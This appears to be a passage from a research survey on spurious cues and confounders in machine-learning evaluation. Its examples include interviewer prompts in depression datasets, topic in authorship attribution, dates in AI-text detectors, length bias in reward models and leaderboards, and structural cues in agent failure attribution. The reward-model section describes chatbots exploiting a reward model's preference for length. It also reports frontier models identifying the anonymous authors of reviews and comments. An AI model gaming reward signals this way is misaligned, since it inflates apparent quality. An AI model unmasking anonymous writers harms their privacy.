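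Ellie's prompts depend on what participants tell her. If someone reports a past diagnosis of depression, she asks whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped. The models focused on these follow-up questions, which come late in the interview. A model given only the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, while one given only the first half scored 0.60. Because the follow-up questions result from an answer about medical history, they would be useless if another interviewer asked everyone about therapy, and they contain no information about how depressed people speak.

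Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison on two more collections. In ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews, interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible, and the creators had matched patients and controls on gender, age and education.

| Interviews | Model | F1, participant's words | F1, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
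| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

In ANDROIDS, matching people on demographic variables did not remove a cue that arose during the interview. The evidence from DAIC-WOZ is weaker than the 2024 study suggested. Its development set has only 35 interviews, and the researchers also used it to choose each model's settings, which inflates the scores. On the 47 test interviews, the graph network's score fell by about 26 points whether it read the interviewer's words or the participant's, and the Longformer did better with the participant's.

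### Topic in authorship attribution

A program that identifies authors should recognise how people write, but most people also write about particular subjects. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) designed a test that separates style from topic. They divided newspaper authors into two groups and trained a classifier on articles about one topic by the first group and another topic by the second. In the test articles, the groups swapped topics. A classifier that recognises only the topic will then choose an author from the wrong group, while one that confuses two similar styles can just as easily choose someone from the right group. Counting the two kinds of error shows how much of the failure comes from topic.

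Features based on grammar, such as sequences of parts of speech, were the least affected by the swap. Classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa did worse than ones that simply counted word sequences. But even grammar varies with topic. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes earlier work in which many supposedly neutral features turned out to depend on topic, and treats the separation of style from content as an open question.

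Translations of the Bible allow a cleaner experiment, because they express the same content in different styles. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa to tell two English translations apart and varied how many passages the two had in common. They measured the overlap as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S),

where C is the passage and S is the translation. When α is 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so content alone gives the answer. When α is 1, every passage appears in both and content is useless.

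| Overlap in training | Accuracy, no overlap in test | Accuracy, full overlap in test |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Partial (α = 0.4) | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| Full (α = 1) | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The model that scored best under familiar conditions had learned almost nothing about style, because its accuracy under unfamiliar conditions was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Balancing the content fixed this, and the score fell by less than 8 points on the test without overlap. Few collections can be balanced this way, because different authors have rarely written the same passage in their own words.

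Without parallel texts, researchers often mask the words that reveal the topic. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) notes that one common method also removes useful grammatical information, and uses a gentler one that replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with their parts of speech. Researchers can also remove the style and leave only the topic, by having a language model rewrite each text neutrally. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), a classifier matched 53.2% of scientific abstracts to the correct author. It was still right for 31.0% of neutral versions generated from the same outlines, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so content alone could account for more than half of its accuracy.

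Topic can also be legitimate evidence. A reviewer's specialism is a useful clue if the aim is only to find out who wrote an anonymous review. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked for the author's name, without a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews. It identified the username behind 79% of comments in a Reddit forum on the C++ programming language but only 13% in one on anthropology. These figures do not measure how much of the success came from style. Rewriting a text with AI hid the author only partly, because clues in the content remained.

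### Source and date in detectors of machine-written text

Datasets for training detectors of machine-written text often take their human examples from before 2022, when chatbots were rare, and generate the machine examples later. Dates and topics can then indicate who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues asked language models to judge 36,427 documents and checked whether the models relied on these cues. In 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts, it cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. For texts in which AI had reworded a person's ideas, its accuracy on who wrote the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used the same reasoning.

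That comparison could mislead because texts with old dates may differ in other ways, so the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the researchers repeated the original prompt. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas, 29 of them to "AI". Changing the date had little effect on the strongest models' answers, even though their explanations mentioned it.

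Changing the years leaves other signs of the period, such as the events a text mentions. Testing on new documents is a better check. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than on older fiction. False positives were also rare. Gemini 4 Carbon labelled one of 9,687 human-written documents as machine-written.

Style is a less reliable guide to which company's model wrote a text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97.5% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they attributed at least 89% of texts from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that their developers had trained them on Claude's output. If so, the detectors correctly recognised Claude's style, but other companies' models had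 learned it too.

### Length, formatting and tone in human preferences

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which a person compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is meant to measure the quality of an answer. Careful answers are often longer and better organised than careless ones, so length and formatting correlate with quality even if nobody values them for themselves.

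Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, a reward model that used only length would fit the data by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. This preference is weak, but the chatbot can exploit it on every prompt by writing more, so training turns a modest correlation in the data into consistently longer answers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that increases in length accounted for most of the reward that chatbots gained in training. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement in the final chatbots.

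Language models that judge other models' answers also prefer longer ones. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, reports a chatbot's win rate, which is how often a model judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) changed only the instruction about answer length, and the same GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then used a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers had the same length, which narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

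### Style control on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Its leaderboard gives each model a strength β, using the Bradley–Terry formula with β in place of r. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, added the style of the two answers to the regression:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

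The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the comparison is

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects γ together, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer by this measure, length accounts for 0.249 of the 0.405 log-odds of winning. Removing the effect of length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

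With style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

### Confounder or part of quality

Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why people vote for longer answers. Two explanations fit the same votes:

- People are impressed by length itself. Subtracting its effect then removes a bias.
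- Longer answers contain more useful detail, and people vote for the detail. Subtracting the effect of length then penalises a model for being helpful.

The regression includes length but no separate measure of useful detail, so γ₁ could be 0.249 under either explanation. As in the earlier two-feature example, more data would not settle which explanation is correct.

Length is also an unusual confounder, because the model affects the length of its answer, which in turn affects the vote. This makes length a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. Keith and colleagues warn that mediators call for different adjustments from confounders. The unadjusted leaderboard measures the whole effect of choosing one model over another, including any effect through length, which may be what a person choosing a chatbot wants to know. The adjusted leaderboard tries to measure what would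 remain if the answers had equal length and formatting, which may be more useful to a developer looking for better reasoning.

An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effect of information better than a regression can. Researchers could pad answers without adding information, or shorten them without losing any, and ask people to vote again. If the padded answers won more often, people would be responding to length itself. But the researchers would have to decide which sentences were padding, and a beginner may need an explanation that an expert finds superfluous. A regression with a single length coefficient for all prompts hides such differences.

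### Reward models trained to ignore style

Newer methods for reward models try to supply the missing comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2025) introduces Crome, which uses a language model to identify attributes that should make an answer better, such as accuracy. Crome then creates two kinds of training pair. In one, the answers differ in an attribute that matters, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better answer. In the other, they differ mainly in irrelevant ways, and the reward model is trained to score them equally. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes in advance. Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with larger gains in some categories. The result depends on which attributes the language model identifies, so Crome doesn't settle whether length should matter but leaves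 that judgement to the language model.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) picked the attributes before testing: length, structure such as lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They exaggerated one attribute at a time and found that preference models chose the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases. Further training on such pairs kept the models' overall accuracy on RewardBench and lowered their mismatch with human preferences from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the mismatch remained even though the training targeted these attributes directly.

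*UNMASK*, the automatic search for cues described earlier, also found spurious patterns in RewardBench2, a later set of preference data. It used only the stages that look for correlations in the data, so it did not test whether any reward model relies on these patterns.

### Whether larger models rely less on cues

A study of model judges provides some of the most direct evidence of how large a confounder's effect can be. Developers use these judges to find the step that caused an AI agent to fail. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark whose creators had inserted one error into each of 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. As a side effect of this procedure, the logs showed the agent's reasoning up to the error and almost never after it. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error in 99.7% of runs, without using the content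 of the text.

Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved this cue and left the error where it was.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no training on the benchmark | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no training on the benchmark | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the benchmark (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
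| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter judge lost about a third as much as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, although both had looked nearly perfect. The two come from different generations of Qwen models, so better pretraining, and not only size, could explain the difference. Pretraining seems to matter by itself, since RoBERTa relied on fewer cues in the *UNMASK* tests than BERT, which had less pretraining. The test with altered dates gave similar evidence, as the changes hardly affected the strongest models but did affect DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

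Other results suggest that more capable models can find more cues. Balepur and colleagues report that models answer correctly without seeing the question more often than in earlier studies. Extra reasoning raised this success rate in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. If a model can recognise an author, the author's reputation could influence how it grades a text, even with the name removed, though Desai and colleagues did not test this.

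Benchmark labels that follow a convention can also hide reliance on confounders in models of any size. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the runs could confirm a decisive error in only 11.1% of failures on one agent benchmark. The other labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always chose the last step was almost always right.

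A larger model can still learn a cue from its training data. Xu and Gao found that adding the extra reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.5 points before the model was trained on the benchmark and by more than 30 points afterward.
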